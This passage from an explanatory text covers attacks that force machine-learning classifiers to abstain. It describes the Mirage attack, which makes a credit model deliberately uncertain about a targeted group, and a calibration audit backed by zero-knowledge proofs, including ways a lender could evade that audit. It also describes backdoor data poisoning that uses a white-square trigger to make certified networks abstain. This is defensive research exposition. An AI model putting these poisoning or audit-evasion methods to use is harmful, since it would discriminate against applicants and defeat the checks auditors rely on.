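- every other class: (1 − ε)/C

With two classes and ε = 0.2, the model learns to give the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. It still ranks the right answer first, but an abstention threshold of 0.7, for instance, would make it abstain on most of the group.

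In a test on credit records, the researchers targeted applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2 percent of all applicants. The model's accuracy on this group was 93.6 percent before the attack and 93.7 percent after it. Its accuracy on all applicants also hardly changed, so an audit that checked only accuracy would have missed the attack. The researchers got similar results with a model that estimates age from photographs, which they made uncertain about white men.

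Mirage leaves a detectable error in the model's calibration. When a well-calibrated model is 60 percent confident, it is right about 60 percent of the time, but on this group the model was right nearly 94 percent of the time. Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit, Confidential Guardian, that runs the model on a set of reference records, sorts the answers into bins by confidence, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. It raises an alarm if any gap exceeds a set limit. Across the five datasets, the gap in the bin that Mirage targeted ranged from 9 to 58 percentage points. It was 11 points on the credit records, where the bin also included other applicants for whom the model's low confidence was genuine, which narrowed the gap.

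The lender may not want to show its model to an auditor, and might submit false confidence scores. The audit therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party prove it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data behind it. The lender commits to a model, and the auditor learns only whether the model passed. On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per credit record, or about seven minutes for 1,000 records. The model for photographs would need about 333 seconds per image, or nearly four days for 1,000.

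A lender could try to evade the audit by lowering confidence less. On the photographs, raising ε from 0.15 to 0.8 cut the gap from 33 points to 9, but the group's confidence scores then overlapped almost entirely with everyone else's, so a threshold could no longer separate them. A more serious weakness is that the reference records must include enough people from the targeted group, and the fewer there are, the harder the attack is to detect. A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, because models can be badly calibrated by accident.

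The audit would probably also miss a lender that discriminates by restricting features. If the lender never asks certain applicants for their credit history, the model may have low confidence in its predictions for them, and that confidence will match its accuracy. An auditor would have to check what information the lender requested from each applicant.

Abstention can disadvantage a group even if nobody intends it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstention rules based on uncertainty can place heavier burdens on protected groups and may amount to unlawful discrimination. It recommends showing human reviewers the model's prediction with a warning that it is uncertain, instead of withholding the prediction. It is still unclear whether this leads to better decisions.

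### Forcing an abstention

An adversary who can hide every feature can make a safe predictor abstain, because all inputs then look the same. Under robust error, this counts as a success for the defence, but the adversary may have wanted the predictor to abstain.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied attacks with this aim. In one example, a sticker on a traffic sign prevents a self-driving car from identifying the sign with confidence, so the driver has to take over. In another, app developers add code that makes an automatic malware scanner abstain. The app store's human reviewers then have to check every app, and updates stop coming out.

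The tests used predictors that answer only when they can prove that no small change to the image would alter the answer. The attacker added randomly labelled images with a small white square in one corner to the training data. These images made up 1 percent of the data, which was enough to make the network unsure about images with the square. In one MNIST test, the predictor could still give a proven answer on 91.5 percent of ordinary images, but on only 15.7 percent of images with the square. An adversary who hides features can cause abstentions without tampering with the training data, for example by leaving an application form blank.

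What this does to the whole system depends on the fallback, meaning whatever happens after an abstention. If a is the share of inputs on which the predictor abstains, Lorenz and colleagues describe the system's average quality and cost as

quality = (1 − a) × quality of the model + a × quality of the fallback

cost = cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback

Suppose the model is right 95 percent of the time when it answers, and a cruder backup program that handles the abstentions is right 70 percent of the time. With an abstention rate of 5 percent, the system is right on 93.75 percent of inputs. An adversary who can force abstention every time reduces this to 70 percent. Human reviewers may be more accurate than the backup, but they take at least seconds per input while a model takes milliseconds, so a large number of abstentions can overwhelm them.

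Asking for the missing features is the most direct fallback, and it works if the values come from a source the adversary doesn't control. A hospital can repeat a test or get the result straight from the laboratory. But an applicant who chose to withhold a mark may withhold it again when asked.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes systems that hand uncertain cases to a human expert from those that fall back on a default or take no action. A human expert helps against hidden features only if they can find out more than the classifier could. The shared-view argument applies to people too, so a doctor who sees only the partial record the classifier saw can't tell apart two patients whose records look identical.

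Abstaining gives no protection if the default decision that follows amounts to choosing a class. The predictor and its default then form a forced classifier, which an adversary can attack. At the clinic, the conservative predictor had a robust error of 19 percent on patients with a fever. If the clinic treats every abstention as "ill", the error rises to 37 percent, the same as with averaging. If it treats every abstention as "healthy", the adversary can hide the results of ill patients, and the error rises to 82 percent. If the clinic repeats the test and classifies the patient with the new result, the error stays at 19 percent, as long as the adversary can't hide that result too.
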